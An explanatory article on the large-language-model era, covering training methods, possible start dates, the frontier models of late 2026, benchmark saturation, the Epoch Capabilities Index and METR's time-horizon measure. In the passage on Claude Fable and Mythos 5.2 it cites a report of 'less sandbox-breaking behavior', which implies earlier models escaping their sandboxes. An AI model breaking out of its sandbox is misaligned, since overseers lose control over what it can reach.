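# The large-language-model era: how recently it began and how fast its capabilities are changing

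## What a large language model is and when the era began

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that developers train to predict text and then adapt to follow instructions and use tools. The best-known products built on such models are OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. The same model can translate a letter, explain a tax form or find a fault in computer code, and since about 2025 the strongest models have also carried out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. No software had that range in 2019. The term "LLM era" is loose, and people date its start anywhere from 2017 to 2022.

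### How developers make one

An LLM works on tokens, which are words and fragments of words. Given a sequence of tokens, the network outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Developers train it on real text by adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, to raise the probability it gives to the token that actually came next. In symbols, training minimises the average of the loss −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) over all the text. The loss on a token is 1.39 if the network gave it a probability of one quarter, and 0.69 if the probability was one half. Developers can train on a great deal of text because nobody has to label it. GPT-3, which OpenAI presented in 2020, has 175 billion parameters. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook revised since, puts the model's training text at 300 billion tokens, and *A Survey of GPT-3 Family Large Language Models Including ChatGPT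 and GPT-4* (2023) lists web pages, Wikipedia and books among the sources.

Predicting varied text well requires many skills. Predicting the token after "the capital of Australia is" requires recalling a fact, and predicting the token after "417 + 206 =" requires addition. To produce text, the trained network picks a likely next token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

After only this training, a network continues text, so it may follow a question with five more questions, as a web page might, instead of answering it. In the post that introduced ChatGPT, OpenAI (2022) described how it addressed this in three steps. First, human trainers wrote conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant, and OpenAI trained the model further on those. Next, trainers ranked several alternative answers to the same message, and OpenAI used the rankings to train a second network,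 a reward model, that scores answers. Finally, an algorithm adjusted the LLM to make high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI repeated this process several times. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers usually fit the scores so that the probability of a person preferring answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), where r is the score. Equal scores mean even odds, and a one-point lead for A means that about 73 people in 100 would pick it.

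Training on people's preferences has known drawbacks. Trainers liked longer answers that looked more thorough, so ChatGPT became wordy. OpenAI also acknowledged that this training had no "source of truth" and that the model sometimes wrote plausible but wrong answers.

A program can check some kinds of answer, such as the solution to a mathematics problem or code that must pass tests. Developers let the model write out a long working before its answer, check the answer automatically, and adjust the parameters to make workings that led to correct answers more likely. LLMs trained with this kind of reinforcement learning are called reasoning models. The idea grew out of a way of writing prompts, the text that a user gives to a model. *Dive into Deep Learning* describes work from 2022 in which researchers got better answers by showing a model worked examples, or just by adding "Let's think step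 by step". Unlike reinforcement learning, which changes the model itself, these prompts draw out an ability that the model already has.

To use tools, a model needs ordinary software around it, called a harness. The model writes a request in a fixed format, for instance to search the web for a phrase. The harness runs the search and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. An LLM that repeats this loop many times to reach one goal is called an agent. At its launch, ChatGPT could not look anything up and declined questions about current topics, citing its lack of internet access, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now*.

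### Three starting dates

*Attention Is All You Need*, published in June 2017 by researchers mostly at Google, introduced the transformer. Earlier language networks mostly read a sentence one word at a time and carried a summary forward. In a transformer, every position in the text draws directly on other positions. The network computes three lists of numbers for each token, a query q, a key k and a value v. The weight that token i gives to token j depends on how well i's query matches j's key, calculated as qᵢ·kⱼ/√d, where d is the length of the lists. The network scales the weights to add up to one, and token i takes in the weighted average of the values. In "the river burst its bank", the position of "bank" can thus take in information from "river" that distinguishes a riverbank from a financial bank. Transformers can process all the positions of a training text at once, so they suit the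 parallel chips used for training, which made very large models practical.

The era could be dated to 2017, when the transformer was introduced, because later models largely used the same design at a larger scale. *Dive into Deep Learning* notes that GPT-3 has the same transformer architecture as its predecessor, GPT-2, apart from a change in the attention pattern. But the 2017 transformer was a translation system, and nobody could have asked it to summarise a contract. If an era is dated by its enabling invention, this one could just as well begin with the neural network.

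*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced GPT-3 in May 2020. Until then, teams adapted a language model to a new task by collecting thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples and training the model further on them. Brown and colleagues instead put the task into the prompt, as an instruction in plain English with anywhere from zero to about a hundred worked examples. To get a translation, a user would write a few English sentences with their French versions, then one more English sentence, and let the model continue. This method, called in-context learning, leaves the model's parameters unchanged. A new use for a language model could now require only a paragraph of writing instead of a dataset, which is the best reason for dating the start of the general-purpose LLM to May 2020.

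It is less clear whether GPT-3 was a break from earlier models or one more step. Brown and colleagues trained eight models of the same family, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, and performance on most tasks rose fairly smoothly with size. The benefit of having examples in the prompt also grew with size, with no threshold at which the ability suddenly appeared. They left open whether the model really learns a new task from the prompt or recognises one from its training. The largest model still did badly on some tests of reading comprehension and on judging whether one sentence follows from another.

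OpenAI opened ChatGPT to the public on 30 November 2022 as a free "research preview". Until then, most people who had worked with an LLM were researchers or programmers, but now anybody with a browser could try one, and very many did. Employers, schools and legislators react to what people around them are doing, so this date is the natural start of the era for questions about customs and law. It is a poor date for capability because, according to OpenAI, ChatGPT's underlying model came from a series that finished training in early 2022, and its training methods were nearly the same as those of InstructGPT, an instruction-following model that OpenAI had released that January.

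Two earlier models complicate the choice among the three. Google's BERT, from October 2018, learned by filling in missing words, and within about a year Google was using it to interpret search queries. A transformer language model was therefore already serving a mass public in 2019, although hardly anyone knew it. GPT-2, from February 2019, could attempt several tasks without extra training. The *Survey* treats in-context learning as GPT-3's departure from both earlier GPT models, but Brown and colleagues credit GPT-2 with the first attempt at it and describe the results as far inferior to those of task-specific training. GPT-3 greatly improved on this existing ability, scoring 81.5 without examples on a test of conversational question answering where GPT-2 had scored 55.

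The sizes make the same point. Brown and colleagues give the parameter counts of the models that led up to theirs:

| Model | Year | Parameters | Multiple of the one before |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 (OpenAI) | 2018 | 100 million | |
| BERT (Google) | 2018 | 300 million | 3 |
| GPT-2 (OpenAI) | 2019 | 1.5 billion | 5 |
| Megatron-LM (Nvidia) | 2019 | 8 billion | 5 |
| T5 (Google) | 2019 | 11 billion | 1.4 |
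| Turing-NLG (Microsoft) | 2020 | 17 billion | 1.5 |
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | 2020 | 175 billion | 10 |

GPT-3 was the largest jump in the series, and it was also the seventh entry in it.

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, closed the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era" (Franzen, 2026, *'Welcome to the AGI era'*). OpenAI's charter defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Brockman gave the arrival of AGI as his personal belief and left it to users to decide whether Astra qualified, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Later writers may adopt that date, but the claim came from a company promoting its new product.

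At the start of December 2026, the era is nine and a half years old if it began with the transformer, six and a half if it began with GPT-3, and four if it began with ChatGPT. GPT-3's release in May 2020 is a reasonable starting point for measuring how fast capabilities grow, because that was when one model could first be tried on almost any task put into words. ChatGPT's release in November 2022 is a better starting point for studying how people have adapted, but it leaves very little evidence. Only about one class of students has completed a four-year degree with ChatGPT available since the first term, having started in the autumn of 2022 and graduated in 2026.

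### From GPT-3 to agents

GPT-3 added the ability to pick up small tasks quickly. Brown and colleagues, for example, gave the model the definition of an unfamiliar word and asked for a sentence using it, which the model could often write after a single example. This ability came mainly from size. GPT-3 had more than a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-2 and was trained with correspondingly more text and computing power. Research on scaling laws examines why greater size helps so dependably. Using GPT-3 well took some skill, since the user had to write the prompt so that the desired answer was its most likely continuation.

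Training models on human feedback to follow instructions removed most of that craft during 2022. A person could now paste in a faulty program, say in ordinary words that it did not work, and get help. In an example from OpenAI's launch post, ChatGPT first asks for more of the code and then suggests that the program may never close one of its channels. That suggestion was wrong, because the second line of the pasted code closes the channel, but ChatGPT did respond to the request as the user had worded it. The post also compares ChatGPT with InstructGPT, showing how much the details of this training mattered. When asked about the time Christopher Columbus came to America in 2015, InstructGPT accepted the premise and replied that he was very excited to be there. ChatGPT pointed out that he had died in 1506 before answering hypothetically.

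GPT-4 followed in March 2023. OpenAI presented it as a further step in scaling up the same approach, but it could now also answer questions about images, such as what a chart shows or what is odd about a photograph. Ordinary users had to wait until the autumn for that feature. OpenAI's technical report included neither the size of the model nor the amount of computing used to train it. Since then, accounts of what changed inside the leading commercial models have relied mostly on what the companies choose to publish, which is usually less than Brown and colleagues published about GPT-3.

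Reasoning models arrived in September 2024, when OpenAI released a preview of a model called o1. People could now give a model problems in which each step depends on the last, such as the harder questions in school mathematics competitions, where earlier models tended to make a mistake and never recover. Reasoning models combine the reinforcement learning on checkable answers described above with the use of far more computing on each answer. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (December 2026) puts them at the core of capability improvements over the past two years. OpenAI sells these models, so its claim alone would be weak evidence, but its competitors have built their products on the same assumption. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), a technical blog's roundup of the vendors' own pages, notes that customers cannot switch reasoning off in Anthropic's newest model.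 They cannot switch it off in OpenAI's newest two either, where the settings range from "low" to "max".

Agents followed in 2025 and 2026. The first widely used ones worked on software. A programmer described a bug, and the agent searched the files, edited them, ran the tests and tried again if they failed. OpenAI extended the idea to office work in general in its launch material for GPT-6 Astra. Franzen describes a model that operates browsers, spreadsheets and desktop programs through the same on-screen interfaces a person would use, so developers don't have to build a connection for each one. Agents rely on tool use, reinforcement learning on long tasks, and harnesses that divide work among many copies of a model.

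The examples Anthropic published with its November 2026 models show how far the division of labour has gone. One of its engineers asked Claude Fable 5.2 to write a prototype operating system, starting from an empty folder. Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) reports that the model coordinated more than 1,000 subagents (other agents given parts of the job) for eight days, and that the result starts up on a laptop with working drivers, file storage and a windowed interface. A similar team of agents took 30 hours to rewrite the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. An earlier research version of Claude had needed 11 days.

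The Fermat proof deserves more trust than the operating system. The company chose the operating system as a demonstration, and Mediasat doesn't report how many other attempts failed or what the eight days cost. Lean checks the Fermat proof independently of Anthropic's judgement, provided that the theorem is stated correctly and no extra assumption has been added. But the task was to translate a proof that mathematicians have had since the 1990s, not to find one. It is also hard to attribute the roughly ninefold speedup, from 11 days to 30 hours, to a better model, because Mediasat gives the number of agents only for the later run. Some of the speedup may have come from using more agents or a better harness.

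### The models of late 2026

A frontier model is one of the most capable at a given date. Three companies replaced theirs within nine days in November 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) is dated 9 November. Google had announced Gemini 4 Carbon as its strongest model on 28 October, in Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon*, and opened it to developers, companies and consumers on 10 November, in Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*. GPT-6.2 Astra and its cheaper sibling GPT-6.2 Sol came out on 17 November, as Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, reported. In OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* the company calls Astra its frontier model for the hardest projects and Sol its model for everyday work. TecAdmin's dates fill in the rest:

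| Date (2026) | Model | Company | Intended use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon | Google | Efficient frontier model |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | Anthropic | Hardest technical work |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | Hardest reasoning tasks |
| 12 November | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | Fast everyday use |
| 16 November | Qwen4-Max | Alibaba | Low-priced frontier-class model |
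| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | OpenAI | Hardest projects; everyday work |
| 18 November | Gemini 4 Neon | Google | Long-running agents |

Meta's Muse Wonder, Kimi K3.1 Pro and Grok 4.7 also came out in the months before, and they scored well below Carbon on one composite index, according to Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Carbon is now available, but only for top-tier subscribers*. TecAdmin compiled its roundup in November, so it would not include a December release.

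Counting such entries is an unreliable way to measure progress. Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026), an article in an Indian newspaper, counts 12 models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta between 7 October and 18 November, and 44 in 2026 up to that point. That is about one a week over the year and one every three or four days in the last six weeks. But the 44 include small, cheap models as well as flagships, and a company that sells a model in four sizes adds four times as many to the count as one that sells a single model. A new entry may also be mainly a price cut. OpenAI claims that GPT-6.2 Astra does somewhat better than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work at less than a third of the cost, and a buyer may care more about the cost.

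The names do not correspond one-to-one with models either. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same model with different safeguards, and Anthropic gives only vetted organisations access to Mythos. When the safeguards block a request to Fable, an older model answers, Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Sizes have also become hard to compare. TecAdmin lists Qwen4-Max at 2.4 trillion parameters, about 14 times as many as GPT-3. But Qwen4-Max is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its network for each token, and that part has 71 billion parameters, less than half as many as GPT-3.

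A bigger difficulty is that release dates record when the public got a model, which is later than when the laboratory had it. OpenAI finished the base model of ChatGPT in early 2022 and released ChatGPT at the end of November, so its staff had the base model for most of that year before the public could use it. Google released Carbon to cybersecurity professionals two weeks before anyone else could buy it, and had already spent five weeks internally testing a companion feature for running teams of agents, according to IBTimes Australia's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Carbon, Its 'Strongest Model' Yet*. Outside bodies, including the UK AI Security Institute, tested the model behind Fable and Mythos before its release. The earlier Claude that spent 11 days on Fermat was a "research version", which suggests that the public never had it in that form.

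According to TecAdmin, the knowledge of GPT-6.2 Astra ends on 18 May 2026. Its training must have continued at least until then, so the delay between the end of training and the release on 17 November was at most six months. This limit does not cover models that a company has trained but not released. OpenAI sold GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra in the autumn, but Amar Ujala's list includes no GPT-6.1 Astra, and the list does not show whether that model never existed or was never released.

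Release dates can give a false picture of the pace of research if the delay between finishing a model and releasing it changes. A constant delay would have little effect, because it would shift every date by the same amount. But a laboratory might finish a better model every four months, at months 0, 4, 8 and 12, while its delays shrink from ten months to eight, six and four. The public would then see new models in months 10, 12, 14 and 16. Releases would come every two months, twice as often as the laboratory finished models, and an outside observer would report an acceleration that never happened. If longer safety testing increased the delays, progress would instead look slower than it was. Release lists therefore show what the public could use on a given day, but they are weak evidence about the speed of research.

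### Doubling time, norm and equilibrium

Most measurements of pace in this field are doubling times, the time an exponentially growing quantity takes to double. If a quantity grows from A to B in a time t, it has doubled log₂(B/A) times, so its doubling time is t divided by that number. For example, GPT-3's context window, the amount of text the model can take in at once, held 2,048 tokens in May 2020. GPT-6.2 Astra's holds 1.05 million, which is 2,048 doubled nine times. Nearly 78 months separate the two models, so the average doubling time is 78/9, or between eight and nine months.

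The same example shows how an average doubling time can mislead. Google had already announced a model with a million-token window in February 2024, so nearly all the growth took place in the first 45 months, with a doubling time of about five months. The usual size at the frontier has barely changed since. Neither period matches the average of eight to nine months, and a prediction made in 2024 from that average would have been far too high for the windows of late 2026. A doubling time only summarises past growth, so predicting whether the growth will continue requires looking at what drives it.

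The other half of the subject is how people and institutions respond, and describing it requires two terms from social science. The first is "norm", a shared rule of behaviour that people follow because they expect others to follow it and to want it followed. Hindustan Times writes that a sustained period of testing before release "has become the norm with frontier AI models". Under this definition, that is a stronger claim than it looks. Several companies tested their models this way in the same season, but each may have had its own reasons and might stop regardless of what the others did.

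An equilibrium is a state in which no party gains by changing its behaviour alone, so it persists while conditions stay the same. In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both charged $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for their top models, down from $10 and $50. Two close rivals in equilibrium would be expected to charge matching prices. But OpenAI had set its old price only eleven weeks earlier, for a model it has since replaced, and conditions have not stayed the same for long enough to show whether the new price would last.

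## What benchmark scores show about the pace

Test scores measure ability more directly than release dates do. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score models, usually with a program that checks each answer. On the hardest benchmarks of the past two years, top scores have often climbed from near zero to most of the marks in about a year. After that, a test can measure little further progress, so hardly any single benchmark covers the whole era. To track progress for longer, the research institute Epoch AI combines dozens of benchmarks into one index, which has grown almost twice as fast since spring 2024 as it did before.

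### How long the hard benchmarks lasted

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems from real software projects, which a model has to resolve by writing code. Humanity's Last Exam collects specialist questions from many academic fields. ARC-AGI-2 consists of puzzles on coloured grids, in which a few examples show how to turn one grid into another. Its successor, ARC-AGI-3, puts a model into small interactive games without instructions. FrontierMath Tier 4 is the hardest level of a set of mathematics problems that Epoch AI maintains.

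| Benchmark | Best score at launch | Later score | Changes to the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 33% (August 2024) | 81% (November 2025) | Developers used different harnesses |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Under 10% (January 2025) | 48% (February 2026) | Organisers removed some questions after launch |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Under 10% (March 2025) | 85% (February 2026) | |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | About 5% (July 2025) | 98% (September 2026) | A corrected set of 43 problems replaced the original 50 |
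| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.5% (March 2026) | 63% (September 2026) | A different harness gave 99.9% on the same day |

QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports the FrontierMath scores, and the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC tests, published those for ARC-AGI-3. Google announced the February scores on Humanity's Last Exam and ARC-AGI-2 for its Gemini 3 Deep Think model. That model is older than any of the late-2026 releases listed earlier, so the best current scores on those two tests are at least that high.

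Epoch AI declared FrontierMath Tier 4 saturated 14 months after its launch, meaning that top scores were too high to distinguish between strong models. Scores rose even faster on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games that people can solve in full. The best model scored 0.5% when the test came out in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% on 24 July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% on 3 September.

### What else moves a score

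The ARC Prize Foundation published two ARC-AGI-3 scores for GPT-6 Astra on the day of the model's release, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Astra scored 62.7% in the foundation's standard harness, which treats every company's model alike, and 99.9% in a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in context during a game. The change of harness raised the score by 37 points, more than the 32-point gap between Astra's standard score and the 30.2% that Opus 5 scored six weeks earlier. Comparing Opus 5's score with Astra's 99.9% would therefore show a gain of 70 points, over half of it due to software around the model.

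The higher score is legitimate, because customers use a model together with a harness, and a company that builds a better harness has improved its product. But scores can show a trend only if they are measured in the same way, and the foundation treats 62.7% as the comparable figure.

Faulty tasks can also shift a score. *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports on the corrected benchmark that Epoch AI published in June 2026. Some errors may have been harmless, but a wrong answer key causes a correct solution to be marked wrong, and fixing the key raises the model's score even though the model hasn't changed. The rise from 5% to 98% therefore reflects both better mathematics and a better test, though repairs alone could hardly explain so large a gap. The set is also small, with 43 remaining problems worth 2.3 points each, so one lucky solution could be mistaken for a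 month of progress.

OpenAI found more serious flaws in SWE-bench Verified, which it had helped to create. It audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. If those tests rejected every correct solution, a model that didn't cheat could score no more than about 84%. The true limit is higher, because a flawed test may still accept some correct solutions, but a slowdown in scores around 80% could easily come from flaws in the benchmark.

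The same audit found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. This is called contamination, and it is hard to avoid here because the problems and their fixes come from public software projects. A model that remembers a fix passes without solving the problem. Contamination raises scores and faulty tests lower them, so the two errors partly cancel, but nobody knows by how much. OpenAI concluded in February 2026 that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability. Epoch AI has since begun an initiative to audit benchmarks, announced in October in *The Epoch Brief* (Stewart, 2026).

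### How an index joins different tests

GPT-2 and GPT-3 would both score zero on FrontierMath, so it could not rank them. An old test of common sense could not reliably rank two recent reasoning models, because both would get nearly everything right. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids this problem by estimating one capability score per model from whichever tests the model has taken. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the index has 41 component benchmarks.

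Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, worked out the method. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped logistic curve:

score = 1 / (1 + e^−α(C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is a slope that sets how sharply scores rise as capability passes difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Ho and colleagues estimated all the values of C, D and α together from 1,324 scores, covering 179 models and 38 benchmarks. Four fifths of the 6,802 possible pairings of model and benchmark had no score. The fit used no release dates or data on computing power, so the upward trend in the results was not built into the method.

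Two models can be compared even if they have taken no test in common. In Epoch AI's *Methodology*, WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning problems, and the original ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, with slopes of 0.08 and 0.21 respectively. Suppose model A has taken only ARC-AGI and scored 25%. Solving the formula for C gives 145.4 + ln(0.25/0.75)/0.21, or about 140. Model B has taken only WeirdML and scored 59%, which gives 145.4 + ln(0.59/0.41)/0.08, or about 150, so B is ten points ahead. The method also predicts their scores on the tests they haven't taken: 39% for A on WeirdML and 72% for B on ARC-AGI.

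The comparison depends on other models that were tested on both benchmarks, because without them the two would have no common scale. If a model scores 50% on each, the benchmarks are equally difficult, and results from weaker or stronger models show how quickly scores on each benchmark rise with capability.

The scale is arbitrary. Adding 100 to every capability and difficulty would leave the predicted benchmark scores unchanged, so Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. A model at 160 is ahead of one at 150 by half the distance between those two reference models, but that does not make it any particular percentage more capable.

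### Why steady progress can look uneven

The same curve explains how saturation distorts a trend. Take a line of models that improves by exactly 14 ECI points a year and gets the scores that the formula predicts on ARC-AGI:

| Year | Capability | Expected score | Gain over the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 117.4 | 0.3% | |
| 1 | 131.4 | 5% | 5 points |
| 2 | 145.4 | 50% | 45 points |
| 3 | 159.4 | 95% | 45 points |
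| 4 | 173.4 | 99.7% | 5 points |

Someone watching only this benchmark would report a breakthrough in year 2 and a stall in year 4, although the pace never changed. Saturation can also hide a change in pace. If progress doubled to 28 points in the last year, the final score would be 99.99% instead of 99.7%, a difference too small to detect with a few hundred questions.

Public attention makes the distortion worse. Designers usually build new benchmarks from tasks that current models fail, so scores start near the bottom of the curve and soon reach the steep part. News stories will then report sudden leaps on new tests at almost any underlying rate of progress. The time scores take to rise from 5% to 95% is a better measure of the pace. With ARC-AGI's slope, that rise covers 28 ECI points, which takes two years at 14 points a year and three and a half years at 8. With WeirdML's gentler slope,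 it would take more than five years even at the faster rate. A short rise is therefore evidence of fast progress only when the benchmarks being compared have similar slopes.

Epoch AI introduced the ECI as "saturation-proof", because new tests can replace old ones as models approach the maximum score. This works only if enough hard tests exist to separate the best models. Ho and colleagues found that their method probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, on which few models had scored well. Scores at the top of the scale therefore depend on the tests whose difficulty is least certain. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update from the evaluation group METR, also describes the abilities relevant to AI research as getting harder to measure.

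A score of 100% would require infinite capability on a logistic curve, so Epoch AI treats any score above 99.9% as 99.9%. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, objects that this choice affects the results. It could, because on a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope, the formula gives a score of 99.9% a capability 11 points higher than a score of 99%. A model's other scores also help determine its index value, so the real effect should be smaller. It would matter most for the newest models, because they have the most near-perfect scores.

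### The acceleration of 2024

Epoch AI found that the best ECI score rose about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year after, a 90% increase in pace. A later Epoch AI analysis starts from September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared, and finds growth of 14 points a year at the frontier and 6 among models without reasoning. The 14 and 15 figures are close enough to count as the same estimate from different starting dates.

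The faster rate since 2024 is better established than the earlier rate, which depends on a handful of old models that were run on few of the tests. One of the oldest at the frontier, Google's GLaM from December 2021, has a score of 109, with an uncertainty interval from 89 to 116. Starting from 109, the frontier climbed about 8 points a year to April 2024. If GLaM's score were 89, the frontier would have climbed 16 points a year, with no acceleration afterward. If it were 116, the frontier would have climbed 5 points a year, and the acceleration would have been far larger than 90%. The fitted trend also uses other models, so it is less sensitive to GLaM's score than this calculation, but Epoch AI advises caution with estimates from before 2023.

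GPT-4 makes it harder to date the change. It led the index from March 2023 until the end of February 2024, the longest run of any model according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), and the next leader scored only 0.3 points higher. OpenAI may have released an unusually strong model early, and a nearly flat year followed by ordinary growth can look like an acceleration.

Ho and colleagues also tested their method for finding accelerations on simulated data. When the simulated pace was constant, the method still reported an acceleration in 38% of cases on average, ranging from 14% to 54% depending on how noisy the data were. When they doubled the pace, the method usually detected the change within two or three months. A reported acceleration is therefore only weak evidence of a real one. If a reader initially gives an acceleration a one-in-five chance, and the method never misses a real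 one, a reported acceleration should raise that estimate to about two in five. On the historical data, the method put the break in April 2024 and found growth 1.95 times as fast afterwards, just short of the twofold threshold that Ho and colleagues had set.

Epoch AI found stronger evidence of acceleration using a different approach. It fitted several kinds of curve to data from 2023 onward and tested how well each predicted results left out of the fitting. Two straight lines, the later one steeper, best described three of the four capability measures: the ECI, METR's measure of how long a task models can complete, and an index of mathematics tests. The fourth measure showed no such change. The acceleration therefore remains even when the poorly measured years before 2023 are left out.

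Reasoning models are the most likely cause. They set every record on the index from September 2024, and a forecast from the trend up to that month would have been somewhat too low for the following year. A break in April comes five months before the first reasoning model, but the data are too sparse to date the break to within a few months. Comparing 14 points a year with 6 probably overstates the effect of reasoning. Once reasoning worked, companies had less reason to put their best effort into models without it, and those models would have fallen behind partly because of that.

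### The record since September 2026

Claude Fable 5.2 set a new ECI record of 174 in November 2026, beating GPT-6 Astra's 169 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). It also scored above the trend that reasoning models had followed before Astra. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June, and five months at the old rate of 14 points a year would have brought the frontier to about 168. Fable 5.2 scored roughly 6 points higher, which is another five months of progress at that rate.

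Bogaart and colleagues call this "just one data point". Astra was also above the trend, by about 3 points on the same calculation, so there are now two high scores in a row. The models come from different companies, which makes an accident at one laboratory a less convincing explanation. But both are at the top of the index, where it is weakest, and some of the gap could come from how the index handles tests on which models score close to the maximum.

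Epoch AI changed its statistical method at the same time. According to *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026), the new version gives better-justified uncertainty estimates and allows direct comparisons between models. For example, it gives a 72% probability that Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5. The change moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by about one point on average, too little to explain Fable 5.2's lead over the trend.

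Since GPT-4, the lead has passed from one company to another eleven times, counting from Epoch AI's table of record-setting models and the two latest records:

| Date | New leader | Company | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 February 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | Anthropic | 126.5 |
| 9 April 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo | OpenAI | 127.6 |
| 20 June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 130.0 |
| 12 September 2024 | o1-mini | OpenAI | 136.6 |
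| 31 March 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 144.6 |
| 16 April 2025 | o3 | OpenAI | 147.1 |
| 18 November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 153.1 |
| 11 December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | 155.1 |
| 9 June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 162.5 |
| 3 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 169 |
| 9 November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 174 |

That is about one change every three months, but the count is uncertain. The new leader's uncertainty interval lay wholly above the displaced model's score in only three of the first nine changes, those to o1-mini, o3 and Gemini 3 Pro. In four of the others the gap was at most 1.2 points, so a few different test results could have reversed the order. The sequence of leaders also depends on the index. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a rival composite, Fable 5.2 took the lead from Google's Gemini 4 Carbon instead of from Astra,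 according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

Frequent changes of leader show that the companies' scores are close, but they don't measure how fast scores are rising. The first four changes took less than seven months in 2024, and the next seven took 26 months, but the measured pace did not fall during those 26 months. At 14 points a year, a 2-point lead equals about seven weeks of progress, so a company can lose first place because its rival's next release comes sooner.

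### One number for many abilities

The ECI treats capability as a single quantity, but a model can do better or worse on a particular benchmark than its overall score predicts. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, while Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, a test that uses images. Google's models tended to show the opposite pattern. Epoch AI now publishes separate indices for fields such as software engineering and mathematics, which *Domain-specific ECI* presents as a way to see how the choice of benchmarks affects a model's score. Todd reported in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic's own version of the index showed Claude Mythos Preview making about six months of progress in two months, although outside estimates for Epoch AI's version put it roughly on trend.

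Nearly all of these benchmarks consist of tasks that a program can mark, and reasoning models are strong because they were trained on answers that a program can check. The tests may therefore favour the kind of ability that improved most after 2024, and averaging over many tests would not remove a bias that they all share. METR's measure also began rising faster in 2024, but it too relies on automatically scored tasks, so its agreement with the ECI is only partly independent confirmation.

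Naam makes the broader form of this argument in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He says that automatic grading favors clear-cut tasks over messy real work, and that records of use inside OpenAI and Google show much weaker performance than the benchmarks suggest. His objection works better against treating a score as the share of a job a model can do than against the claim that models have improved quickly, because scores on tests as different as research mathematics and unfamiliar games have risen from near zero to high levels. More benchmarks of the same kind cannot settle how much of the acceleration carries over to work that no program can grade.

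## How long a task models can complete

Most benchmark scores, such as 63% on a set of games, do not help anyone decide which jobs to give a model. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, instead measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The horizon of the best models rose from about four minutes in March 2023 to at least 16 hours in early 2026, and since 2024 it has doubled every three to four months. On real work inside OpenAI and Google, models succeed much less often than METR's results suggest.

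### From human timings to a horizon

METR begins with a collection of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with a program that checks the result. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) describes some of them. The easiest, such as a factual question about a programming language, take a person a few seconds. Speeding up a tool that tests trading strategies takes about eight hours, and fixing the control program of a four-wheeled robot takes about 30 hours.

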